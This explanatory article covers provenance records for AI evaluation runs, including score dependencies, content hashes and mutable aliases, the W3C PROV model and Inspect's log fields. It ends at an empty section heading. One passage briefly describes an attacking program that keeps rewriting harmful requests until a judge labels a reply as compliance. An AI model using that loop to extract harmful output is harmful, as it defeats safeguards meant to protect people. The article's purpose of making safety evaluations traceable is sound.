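# Provenance Records for AI Evaluation Runs

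## What an evaluation score depends on

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations produce a single number, or score, such as the share of exam questions a model answered correctly or the share of harmful requests it refused. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and other people may rely on them long afterwards. Besides the model itself, a score depends on the test items, the software that presented them to the model, many settings and, to some extent, luck. A provenance record is a structured statement of the inputs, software, settings and people that produced a result.

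Each score comes from an evaluation run, which is one execution of a test on one model, from loading the data to computing the final score. A dependency of the run is anything that could alter the score if it changed, whether or not anyone recorded it.

### The steps of a run

A program called the harness runs most of the evaluation. It first loads the test items, so the score depends on which questions the dataset contains, which version is used, and which reference answers come with it. Even a well-known dataset's name may not specify these details. SecBench, a cybersecurity test, reportedly has 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 of them were released. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight such tests and could score SecBench on only 661 questions, the ones available in English.

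Next the harness inserts each item into a template to make a prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four code libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found four different templates and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. (Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.) One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and temperature, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few questions.

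The model then generates its answers, using sampling parameters that set the temperature, the maximum length of an answer, and any "stop sequence", a string at which generation halts. A careless choice of these parameters can ruin a result. One test in the audit by Berriche and colleagues stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the harness collected empty answers. Repairing the generation settings and removing the reasoning text before scoring raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

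A score also depends on the software that serves the model. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models through five serving programs with all sampling randomness switched off. For Llama 3.2 1B, scores under the program Ollama differed from the baseline by an average of 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 3 1B's scores barely changed. Ollama also downloads its own converted copy of the weights, so the same model name referred to different files.

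Many tests now let the model act as an agent, which works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a command line. These tests use a scaffold, which is the code, system prompt and tool definitions that let the model act. Many authors also call this the harness. The tests also use an environment image, the packaged file system and software in which the agent or the test code runs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

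Gaps that large are not typical. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to agents' scores, with separate terms for the model and the scaffold. The estimated gap in raw score was 0.451 between the strongest and weakest model, and 0.087 between the best and worst of four scaffolds. The choice of model therefore mattered about five times as much on average, though a scaffold could still have a large effect on a particular model or test.

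After collecting the model's answers, the harness scores them. For multiple-choice questions, it may search the text for a letter, and for programming tasks, it runs the code against a set of tests. Open-ended answers often need a judge model, a second language model that grades the first model's answers. For instance, if a developer sends a model 2,000 harmful requests, a judge model may decide which replies count as compliance. The score then also depends on the judge model and its instructions.

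Finally, analysis code combines the individual scores, usually into an average. The denominator is easy to overlook. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with infrastructure. A model that solved 340 problems would score 71.3% with a denominator of 477, but 68% with a denominator of 500.

### The score as a function

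Berriche and colleagues write the whole chain as a nested function. Let D be the dataset, P the construction of prompts, I the generation of answers, E their extraction and scoring, and A the aggregation. The score of a model m is then

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The order has a practical consequence. A new scoring rule leaves stored answers intact, so an evaluator can apply it to the old answers and measure its effect exactly. A new prompt or temperature requires new answers, and the comparison then includes whatever else differed between the two rounds of generation. For record-keeping it is more useful to list everything that goes in:

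score = f(model, dataset, scaffold, sampling parameters, environment, judge, scoring and analysis code, chance)

Here the environment includes the software that serves the model, and the code includes the harness's prompt templates.

Chance can affect a score even when everything else stays the same. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, repeated published runs of WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge. The test uses a temperature of 1, so a model's answers can vary between runs, and the individual scores matched in only about 92% of cases.

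Evaluators usually report sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 × s/√N on either side of the score, where N is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item scores. With 2,000 requests and a compliance rate of 5%, the interval extends about one percentage point on either side. The formula does not account for choices made in setting up the run, such as the prompt, judge and temperature. In the simulations of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the variance from these choices does not shrink as N grows. A larger test can therefore give a narrower interval around a score that would have been different with another judge.

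### Names, hashes and aliases

Recording a dependency requires identifying it, and a name is often not enough. The table lists common names alongside the details that would identify each dependency exactly.

| Dependency | What people often write | What identifies it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Model with public weights | Model name | Content hash of the weight files |
| Model behind a company's interface | Model name or alias | A fixed model ID, on the company's word |
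| Dataset | "MMLU" | Commit, or content hash of the items |
| Scaffold | Product name | Commit, with the prompts and tool definitions |
| Sampling parameters | "Default settings" | The values themselves |
| Environment | Image tag such as "latest", name of the serving software | Image digest, exact version of the serving software |
| Judge | Model name | As for the model, plus a hash of the grading prompt |
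| Scoring and analysis code | Name of the harness | Commit |
| Chance | Nothing | Nothing; repeated runs show its size |

A content hash, also called a digest, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of software, computes one for every file it stores. Its manual gives the example of a file, test.txt, that contains the words "version 1". The hash is

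83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30

Change the 1 to a 2 and the hash becomes

1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a

The file is still named test.txt, so the name alone does not reveal the change. Comparing the recorded hash with the new one does, even if the old file was not kept, but it does not show how large the change was or whether it matters.

A commit identifies one exact state of a code repository. Git computes it from the hashes of all the files together with the author, the time, a message and any preceding commit. Changing any file therefore leads to a new commit. Saving identical files at another time does too, so two different commits may contain the same code.

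A mutable alias is a name whose owner can point it at something different later. According to Docker's documentation, tags on Docker Hub, a service that distributes environment images, are mutable by default. An evaluator who recorded only the tag "latest" in January may therefore get a different image in June. Fetching an image by its digest always returns the exact version. Datasets raise the same problem. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* explains that one dataset name may cover several versions, which users can select by tag, branch or commit. A commit identifies an exact version, whereas a branch such as "main" moves with each update.

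Model names are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. Readers cannot tell this from the names alone. Outsiders cannot hash the weights of either model, so they rely on the company's assurance that a fixed ID keeps the same weights. The company also warns that the surrounding infrastructure, including safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change under a fixed ID and cause minor differences in behavior. In a test of harmful requests, a change to the safety classifiers could directly affect the score.

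Item numbers can mislead in the same way. Batzner and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on Entity-Matching, a test that asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The published run and the new one each had 1,000 items. All the item numbers matched, but none of the content hashes did. The harness used a fixed random seed to sample rows from a table, but a newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the rows in a different order, so the same files, seed and instructions produced a different test.

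### One test, two scores for LLaMA 65B

In the best-known discrepancy of this kind, users of Hugging Face's public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, noticed in 2023 that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations of MMLU on the same models. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, and 63.6 with the test creators' original code. It scored 48.8 with the LM Evaluation Harness, which the nonprofit EleutherAI maintains and the leaderboard used.

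The prompts differed slightly, and the scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its answer. HELM required the model to produce the right letter as its next piece of text, so any other word counted as an error. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

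No fixed correction converts MMLU scores from HELM into scores from EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B by 63.7 to 57.1 under HELM but trailed it by 48.8 to 52.7 under the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored higher under the harness than under HELM, unlike the other two. Hugging Face published the commits of the code it had used. These soon became important because contributors rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original MMLU implementation, after which "MMLU with the LM Evaluation Harness" could mean two different tests.

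Stanford's researchers later tried to get around the problem by rerunning the test themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models with standardized prompts, released every prompt and prediction, and compared the results with the developers' figures. The researchers still had to make an exception for Claude's prompts.

### What a record is for

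An outdated or misread score can do more harm when a safety argument rests on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evidence node is the point in that argument where a claim rests on a particular result. For example, the claim that a model's safeguards work might rest on its score on those 2,000 harmful requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports and to describe the tested system, including its tools and safeguards. These details help a reader at publication, but the provider may later update a classifier, or the dataset's maintainers may correct its answers, while the text of the safety case stays the same. Readers of an old result therefore need a way to learn that something it depends on has changed.

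People also keep records for other purposes, which have different requirements. Rerunning a test requires the most, because the evaluator needs the actual files, a working environment and access to the model. A hash can confirm that a file is the right one, but a lost file cannot be recovered from its hash. Once a company retires a model, an exact rerun is impossible even with a complete record.

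A reader comparing two results needs the same details about both runs, but may not need to run anything. If the two LLaMA scores had come with the name and commit of the code that produced them, a reader could have seen that they were not comparable.

Detecting changes requires recording an identifier for each dependency at the time of the run and later comparing it with the current one. This can work even when a rerun is impossible. A mismatch is only a reason to investigate, since correcting a spelling mistake alters a hash just as replacing an answer key does. Matching identifiers do not rule out a change, because a provider can change its safety classifiers and keep the same model ID.

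## The W3C PROV model applied to one evaluation run

A list of dependencies with exact identifiers shows what went into a run, but not which step used which input. If the judge model changes, an evaluator needs to know which steps used it, because the change may affect only the last part of the work. PROV, a set of specifications for provenance records, can express these connections. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published it in April 2013. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) describes PROV's purpose as letting different systems exchange provenance information.

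W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains PROV, a general-purpose provenance model, using the example of a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. A blogger suspects an error in the chart, follows its provenance record back through the steps that produced it, and finds that the government dataset lacks figures for one zip code. The agency issues a corrected dataset, and the chart's maker draws a new chart from it. An evaluator can trace a doubtful score in much the same way.

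### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) specifies a data model with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a model or a score. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. The term is broader than "AI agent" and includes the person who starts an evaluation. A record can describe the same thing as both an entity and an agent, but the versions of a tested model are easiest to track if the model is recorded as an entity.

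Relations connect these types. The table gives the ones that an evaluation run needs most.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | Judging used the stored answers |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | Judging produced the labels |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came at least partly from another | The score came from the labels |
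| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The evaluator ran the judging |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The evaluator answers for the score |
| wasRevisionOf | One entity is a revised version of another | Version 2 of the requests corrects version 1 |
| specializationOf | One entity is a more specific form of another | The March snapshot is one form of "judge-latest" |

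The links have past-tense names because a record describes what has already happened. Most of them point from the later thing to the earlier one.

In PROV, an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Likewise, a harness might load a file of reference answers that the judge never sees, in which case the judge's scores do not derive from that file. PROV has no test for whether one entity influenced another, so whoever writes the record has to decide whether to claim derivation.

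### The graph of one run

In the test of 2,000 harmful requests, a judge model decides which replies comply. The first activity, generation, uses the requests, the tested model, a prompt template that includes the system prompt, and the sampling parameters. It generates a file of 2,000 replies.

The second activity, judging, uses those answers, the judge model, and a grading prompt. It also uses the original requests, since the judge model needs them as context for the answers. It generates 2,000 labels, each "complied" or "refused". Finally, aggregation uses the labels and a short analysis script to generate the score, "20 complied, 1.0%".

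W3C designed a text notation, PROV-N, for people to read. The core of the record could look like this:

```
entity(ex:requests1, [ex:items=2000])
entity(ex:score1, [prov:value="20 complied, 1.0%"])

used(ex:generation1, ex:requests1, -)
used(ex:generation1, ex:model1, -)
used(ex:generation1, ex:template1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:answers1, ex:generation1, -)

used(ex:judging1, ex:requests1, -)
used(ex:judging1, ex:answers1, -)
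used(ex:judging1, ex:judgeMarch, -, [prov:role='ex:judge'])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:labels1, ex:judging1, -)

used(ex:aggregation1, ex:labels1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:score1, ex:aggregation1, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:judging1, ex:evaluator, -)
```

The prefix "ex:" marks names made up for the example, and each dash marks an omitted optional detail, usually the time. A fuller record would declare every entity and give its content hash, commit or fixed model ID as an attribute. It would also include the sampling parameters, grading prompt, analysis script, harness and serving software.

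Now suppose the evaluator reached the judge through a mutable alias, "judge-latest", which pointed to one snapshot in March and another in June. The record can treat the alias and both snapshots as separate entities:

```
specializationOf(ex:judgeMarch, ex:judgeLatest)
specializationOf(ex:judgeJune, ex:judgeLatest)
```

The March run then refers to the March snapshot, whatever the alias points to later.

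A corrected dataset gets a new entity too. PROV-N writes a revision as a derivation with a type attached:

```
wasDerivedFrom(ex:requests2, ex:requests1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

Other PROV notations have wasRevisionOf as a separate relation. Adding the revision does not change the record of the old run, which still points to version 1.

### Bundles

A reader may also want to know who wrote a record, and when. PROV handles this with a bundle, which is a named set of provenance statements that counts as an entity itself. A record can therefore have its own provenance:

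```
entity(ex:record1, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:record1, -, 2026-03-14T18:00:00)
wasAttributedTo(ex:record1, ex:evaluator)
```

If the run finished on March 14, these lines indicate that the evaluator wrote the record the same day. A bundle lets the reader distinguish this record from one that someone pieced together in June from memory and old emails, which would deserve less trust.

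Several people can describe the same result in separate bundles. W3C gives two accounts of one of its own draft documents as an example, one from the authors' viewpoint and another of the official publication process. An outside auditor could publish a bundle about the 1.0% score that disagrees with the evaluator's. PROV keeps the two accounts separate and attributes each to its source, but the reader has to decide which to believe.

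### Queries in both directions

A backward query starts from a result and finds its sources, to answer a question such as "Which version of the requests is behind this 1.0%?" It follows "wasGeneratedBy" from the score to the aggregation activity, then "used" from there to the labels and the analysis script. The labels lead to the judging activity, which leads to the judge, the grading prompt, the answers and the requests. The answers lead to the generation activity and its inputs. The query stops when there are no more links to follow.

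A forward query follows the same links in reverse. Suppose the evaluator discovers that the March judge often mistook sarcastic refusals for compliance. The query finds every activity that used this judge, then everything those activities generated, continuing to the final scores. If the March judge also graded three other models, the query returns their scores as well. The evaluator could then check any safety case that relies on any of these scores. This works only if all the records use the same identifier for the judge, since PROV treats two entities as the same when their identifiers match.

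In PROV, neither specializationOf nor membership in a collection counts as an influence, so a query that follows only influences will not get from "judge-latest" to the March snapshot. Revisions can make a forward query return too much. If the query starts from a faulty version 1 of the requests, it also reaches version 2, which derives from version 1, and every score computed with the corrected file. To find the outdated scores, the evaluator needs the paths that do not pass through version 2.

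A path through the graph also does not prove that one item affected another. W3C's *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (2013) contains no rule that makes derivation transitive, so C can derive from B, and B from A, without C deriving from A. If a week-long judging job labels one model's answers on Monday and another's on Friday, and the record treats the job as a single activity, a backward query from Monday's labels will return Friday's answers, which cannot have affected them. Recording the job as two activities removes the false link. An unrecorded input causes a worse error, because a forward query cannot start from something missing from the graph.

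### Rescoring and rerunning

A forward query finds the affected results and shows how much work the evaluator has to repeat. A query from the judge reaches the labels and the score but not the stored answers, so the evaluator only has to rescore those answers with a new judge. A query from the prompt template also reaches the answers, so the evaluator has to send all 2,000 requests to the model again.

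| What changed | What it may affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model, prompt template or sampling parameters | Answers, labels, score | Generation, judging, aggregation |
| Wording of the requests | Answers, labels, score | The same, for at least the reworded requests |
| Judge model or grading prompt | Labels, score | Judging, aggregation |
| Analysis script | Score | Aggregation |

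A note that "the prompt changed" is too vague, because a new system prompt requires a rerun, while a new grading prompt requires only rescoring.

Suppose the June judge labels 34 of the stored answers as compliance, which gives a score of 1.7%. The evaluator adds the new judging activity, labels and score to the graph and keeps the old ones. Both scores are based on the same answers, so randomness in the tested model cannot explain the difference. Randomness in the judge might explain it, and running the March judge again would show how much its labels vary. The evaluator can also read the answers on which the two judges disagree.

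In *AuditKIT*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation library that can store a model's outputs once and score them later with other metrics. It gives each scoring configuration a fingerprint, a single hash computed from the model's identity, the data, the metrics and the settings. Arora and colleagues caution that matching fingerprints do not guarantee identical results. When two fingerprints differ, they do not show which of these inputs changed, so the evaluator has to compare the configurations to decide whether to rescore the stored outputs or rerun the model.

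If a company has retired the tested model, rescoring the old answers may be the only option left. PROV can record the retirement with the relation wasInvalidatedBy, which means that an entity is no longer available for use, not that results obtained with it are invalid. If someone has deleted the answers, the model has to be rerun even when only the judge has changed.

The shortcut also fails if the judge influences the answers. In some tests, an attacking program rewrites each request until the judge labels a reply as compliance. A different judge would stop the attack at a different point, so the model would receive different requests. A graph shows this dependence if it records each round separately and includes the labels from one round as inputs to the next. A record that treats the whole attack as one generation activity may hide the dependence, and the evaluator might then rescore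 answers that the model would never have given under the new judge.

### What PROV leaves open

PROV defines the general structure of a record, but it has no built-in type for a benchmark, a judge or a refusal label, and W3C leaves each application to define its own roles. If one laboratory gives a model the role "judge" and another uses "grader", a search for "judge" across both sets of records will miss the second laboratory's models.

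A single dependency, such as the harness, can fit into the model in several ways. The harness code is an entity that the run used, and the running program is a software agent associated with the run. The code could also be a plan, PROV's term for a set of steps that an agent meant to follow. W3C's rules imply that an activity was influenced by the entities it used and the agents associated with it, but they include no such inference for plans. A forward query built on those rules would miss the link between a run and a harness recorded only as a plan. Recording the harness commit with "used" avoids this problem.

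PROV also does not specify how detailed a record should be. If each file is one entity, the run above needs ten entities and three activities. Recording every request, answer and label separately takes 6,000 entities, and giving every answer its own generation and judging steps adds 4,000 activities. The extra detail can save work. If the dataset's maintainers reword 12 requests, the detailed graph identifies the 12 affected answers, while the coarse one marks the whole file as affected.

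Timing can also rule out recording all the answers as one entity. In PROV, an entity becomes available for use only after its generation is complete. If a harness sends each answer to the judge as it arrives, judging starts before the full file of answers exists. A record with accurate times and one entity for the whole file would then show judging using the file before it was generated. The evaluator can avoid this by recording each batch or each answer as a separate entity.

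A checking program could catch that contradiction, since W3C defines a "valid" record as one that describes a consistent history. A valid record does not have to be true. If the evaluator used the June judge but wrote down the March one, the record would still pass. W3C recommends checking validity but does not require it. Incomplete records are also acceptable. In the newspaper example, the company that made the chart omitted its software. A missing link therefore does not show that there was no dependency.

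### Extensions for machine learning

W3C expected others to add vocabularies for their own fields, and several groups have done so for machine learning. An early one, PROV-ML, appeared in *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020). It has classes for the stages of training a model and the data they use. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) object that PROV-ML's fixed phases of data curation, data preparation and learning are too restrictive. They also describe MLflow2PROV, which extracts PROV graphs from experiments tracked in the program MLflow and adds information from Git.

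The same researchers built yProv4ML, a library that writes records in PROV-JSON, a file format for PROV data. A developer places one command at the start of a program and another at the end, and logs files, parameters and measurements in between (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025, *yProv4ML*). Users can label measurements as training, validation or evaluation, but the library's published examples are about building models: a small classifier of handwritten digits, training benchmarks on more than 500 graphics processors, and a network that predicts tropical cyclones.

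*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to an evaluation's generation step. It extends PROV with classes for a prompt, a call to a model, the response, and the model itself with its provider and temperature. Souza and colleagues designed it for queries much like the ones above, such as which later outputs a particular AI decision affected, and demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In that workflow, GPT-4o chooses among control options for each layer, and every choice informs the next. An evaluator could reuse the classes for both the tested model and the judge, but would have to put the requests, labels and score in a general class for domain data.

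RO-Crate, a format for packaging research data with descriptions of it, has profiles that deal more directly with the level of detail. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023) presents three. Process Run Crate describes the execution of one or more tools, and Workflow Run Crate describes a computation that follows a predefined workflow. Provenance Run Crate must also record each tool execution within the workflow, and it covers intermediate outputs. For the 2,000 requests, these outputs would include the stored answers. If the record omits them, a reader cannot tell that rescoring is possible. The profiles' developers started from a list of questions users wanted to answer, and they test the profiles by running queries for those questions on sample records. Evaluators could draw up a similar list, beginning with "Which scores depend on this judge?"

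These extensions have no known use in evaluations of language models, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. Padovani and colleagues give some reasons why machine learning developers in general make little use of provenance tools: the records are large and hard to visualize, adding the tools takes work, and the benefits often come later.

Newer evaluation tools tend to write records in their own formats. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations that use judge models, saves a file with the code's commit, the software versions, all arguments including defaults, the exact command, and hashes of the judge prompts. The paper calls this sufficient to reconstruct any evaluation, but reconstruction is impossible if a company has since retired the judge. W3C intended PROV as a common format that other systems could export their records to, so a converter for such files seems feasible.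 Whoever writes the converter would first have to work out which arguments went to generation and which to judging.

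## What Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness record by default

Two widely used harnesses, Inspect and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, automatically record many of a run's dependencies, so an evaluator gets a partial provenance record without adding a separate tool. Inspect is from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The LM Evaluation Harness is the one that produced the low MMLU score for LLaMA 65B. Both use their own file formats instead of PROV.

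### The Inspect log

In Inspect, a task combines a dataset with the code that puts each item to the model and the code that scores the answers. A sample is one test item together with what happened when the model attempted it. Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents the fields. For the 2,000 harmful requests, the top of the log might look like this, shortened and with invented values:

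```
status: success
eval:
  run_id: run-0314
  created: 2026-03-14T09:00:00Z
  task: harmful_requests
  task_version: 1
  task_args: {language: en}
  dataset: {name: requests, location: data/requests.jsonl, samples: 2000}
  model: lab/model-1
  model_generate_config: {temperature: 0.7}
  model_roles: {grader: {model: lab/judge-latest}}
  config: {token_limit: 1000, epochs: 1}
  revision: {type: git, origin: (server), commit: 9c41e07, dirty: true}
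  packages: {inspect_ai: (version)}
```

Inspect's log has separate identifiers for the run, the evaluation and the task, which are useful when an error interrupts a run. If the evaluator retries the run, Inspect creates a new log with the same task ID and reuses the samples already completed. It matches old samples to new ones by their IDs, which may stay the same when someone rewords a prompt. A retried run could therefore combine answers to the old and new wording in one score, while the new log records only one commit. Each sample's start time can help a reader notice this.

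Inspect logs two lists of task arguments, one with only the arguments that the evaluator passed and another that also includes the defaults. The second list shows which values the run used even if a default later changes. Inspect logs the same two lists for the solver, its term for the code that obtains an answer. A solver can be anything from a single prompt to a complete agent scaffold.

The generation settings entry lists only the settings that the evaluator specified. If the evaluator left the temperature unset, the model provider's default applied, and the entry does not show its value. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default also keeps, elsewhere in the log, the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails. For several providers it also stores the ID of each request, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular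 answer.

A judge model usually appears under the model roles, which are labels, such as "grader", that the task's code uses to refer to models. If the evaluator instead passes the judge to the scoring code as an argument, it should appear with the scorer's arguments. In the example, the judge's name is an alias that can be moved to a different snapshot, so this entry does not establish which snapshot graded the answers. Each sample also lists any fallbacks, in which another model replaced the requested one.

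Because the log's header includes the roles, an evaluator can run a simple version of the forward query from a judge to its scores. UK AISI provides a function that lists the logs in a folder and can filter them by header. An evaluator who discovers a fault in one judge can use this function to find every log that names that judge, without loading the answers.

### The commit and the dirty flag

The revision entry contains the address of the repository's server, the commit, and a "dirty" flag. The flag is true if the evaluator's copy of the files (the working tree) has uncommitted changes or untracked files.

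A commit identifies only what someone has saved to the repository's history. An evaluator might add a sentence to the grading prompt, telling the judge to count partial answers as compliance, and start the run without committing the change. The log would then give the previous commit, and a colleague who downloaded it would run the test with the old prompt. The dirty flag shows that there were uncommitted changes, but not which file changed or how.

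The flag also gives false alarms, since a file of personal notes in the folder is enough to set it. Inspect's own logs may set it too. Inspect saves them in a subfolder of the current directory by default, so unless the evaluator has configured Git to ignore that subfolder, the first run's logs are untracked files when the second run starts. People who see the flag on every log are likely to start ignoring it.

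Files may also have changed even when Git reports a clean working tree. Git normally skips ignored files in this check, and people often set it to ignore large datasets. Edits to a library elsewhere on the machine do not set the flag. The simplest precaution is to commit everything before an important run. Saving the output of "git diff" also preserves edits to tracked files, though it omits new files.

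The log also lists package versions, but UK AISI's documentation does not specify which packages. In the Entity-Matching example, a new version of pandas changed the test, so it is worth checking that the list includes the libraries that prepare the data.

### Limits and changes during a run

Inspect can limit the messages, tokens, turns, time or money that each sample uses. The log stores these limits along with settings such as the number of repetitions and what to do after an error. If a limit stopped a sample, the sample's entry records which one. The results also include how many samples finished without error and how many each scorer did or did not score. A reader can use these counts to check a score's denominator and spot cases like OpenAI's use of 477 of 500 problems.

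An evaluator can change some settings during a run. Inspect adds each change to a list, along with the new value, who made the change, the time, and a reason if the person gave one. Each entry also shows whether the change affected only this task or every task in the same process.

For example, many replies to the harmful requests might reach the limit of 1,000 tokens, and the evaluator might raise it to 4,000 after 1,200 requests. The settings at the top of the log would still show 1,000. UK AISI provides a function that applies the changes in order and returns the final settings, here 4,000. Neither figure is right for the whole run, but the log also records the token, message and time limits that applied to each sample, which show that 1,200 requests had the lower limit. The lower limit could affect the score, because a judge may treat a reply that stops before any harmful detail as a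 refusal.

### What the log leaves out

As of November 2026, the documented dataset entry contains a name, a location, the number of samples, their IDs and whether Inspect shuffled the samples. It has no content hash, so if someone corrects 12 samples without changing their IDs, the entry stays the same. The commit would reveal the correction if the dataset file is in the code repository, but many datasets are stored elsewhere.

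Someone with an old log can partly repair this gap by hashing the log's inputs and reference answers and comparing the hashes with those of the current dataset. The log contains these texts in full for every sample unless the evaluator turned off sample logging. The method does not cover files that a sample copies into its environment, because the log lists them without a hash.

The entry for the sandbox, the isolated environment where a model's code runs, has a similar gap. It holds a type and an optional configuration file, but no image digest. A configuration file that specifies the image by digest, instead of by a tag such as "latest", fills the gap if someone keeps the file.

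An evaluator can also add a dataset hash or an image digest to the log's free-form metadata. The schema does not define names for these values, so teams would have to agree on names before anyone could search all their logs at once.

Inspect can export a run's configuration and start a new run from it. According to UK AISI, the exported file contains the task, model, model roles, generation parameters, solver and evaluation settings. This list does not include the commit or package versions, so the evaluator has to restore the old code and libraries separately.

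### Task versions in Inspect Evals

A task version is meant to change only when the difference matters, whereas a commit changes with every edit. Inspect Evals, a companion library of more than 200 ready-made tasks, gives each task a version of the form N-X, such as 3-A. According to UK AISI's *Task Versioning*, N rises when a change could make results for the same model non-comparable, such as a correction to the dataset, a new prompt, a different scoring rule, or a bug fix that affects results. X advances when a change affects how people call the task. For example, renaming the argument "max_toks" to "max_tokens" would advance X because old commands would fail. Neither part moves backward, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

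Only N appears as the task version in a log. UK AISI's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives an example from MLE-bench, in which agents enter machine learning competitions. Version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. GPT-4o's results on one subset of the competitions were:

| Result | Version 3-A | Version 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | 90.9% | 90.9% |
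| Score above the median | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Any medal | 18.2% | 31.8% |

UK AISI attributes the higher scores to the longer time limit but warns that differences within the standard error are probably noise. Both gaps are 13.6 percentage points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points for the median and 13 for medals. The maintainers were right to raise N, since more time could help an agent, but these runs do not show that it did.

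UK AISI also states that two logs with the same task version have comparable results. That is true only if maintainers notice every change that matters, because they raise N by hand. When someone proposes a change to the library's code, the maintainers can consider whether to raise N. But changes can also happen outside the library, such as when a dataset's host replaces a file, a company moves a judge model's alias to a new snapshot, or an image tag starts to refer to a new build. The task's code stays the same in each case, so the maintainers may never find out.

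Two runs of the same version can also differ in their settings. Besides the longer time limit, MLE-bench 4-B let users choose how much processing power and memory the agent gets. One version 4 run might use far more of both than another, so a reader has to compare the task arguments as well as the version.

N can rise for a task even when its old and new results remain comparable. This happens because some evaluations contain several tasks that share a changelog, and the maintainers raise their versions together. Fortress, for instance, has an adversarial task and a benign one, and a correction to the adversarial requests would raise N for both, even though results on the benign requests would still be comparable.

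Inspect Evals adopted the N-X version scheme on February 18, 2026. Earlier versions could look like "2.0.1", so an evaluator comparing an older log with a recent one has to check the changelog or the code's history. Tasks outside Inspect Evals do not have to follow the scheme, so a company that wrote its own test would need its own rule for when to raise the version number.

### Edits and invalidated samples

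People sometimes correct results after a run. A reviewer who reads the 20 replies the judge labeled as compliance might find that one is a sarcastic refusal. Inspect's function for changing that label keeps the original value in the score's history and adds an entry with the new value, the author, the time and an optional reason. Inspect then recalculates the overall score, which falls from 1.0% to 0.95%.

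Inspect recalculates the metrics using the code available at the time of the edit. If someone has changed a custom metric since the run, the new overall score may reflect both the corrected label and the changed code. The revision entry still gives the commit from the original run.

Edits to tags and metadata go into a separate list, also with an author and an optional reason. The original values stay in the log. A team could use this to mark a log as "needs_qa" and later as "qa_passed", with the name of the person who checked it.

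An evaluator can also mark samples as invalid. This is useful when there is no correct label to enter, such as when 50 requests reached the model while its safety classifier was offline. For each invalidated sample, Inspect records the time, the author and any reason the author gave. It also sets a flag in the log header, so readers can see that the log contains invalidated samples without loading them. Unlike PROV's wasInvalidatedBy, Inspect's invalidation is a judgment about the result.

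Inspect automatically retries an invalidated log the next time the evaluator runs the set of evaluations that contains it. UK AISI does not say that invalidation recalculates the score, so a flagged log's published score may still include the invalid samples. The function that reverses an invalidation does not take an author or a reason.

All these histories record only edits made through Inspect's functions. According to a passage on security in its documentation, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." Someone could change a label with another program and leave no entry in the history. Detecting that would take a signature, or a log hash that someone else keeps.

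### What the LM Evaluation Harness saves

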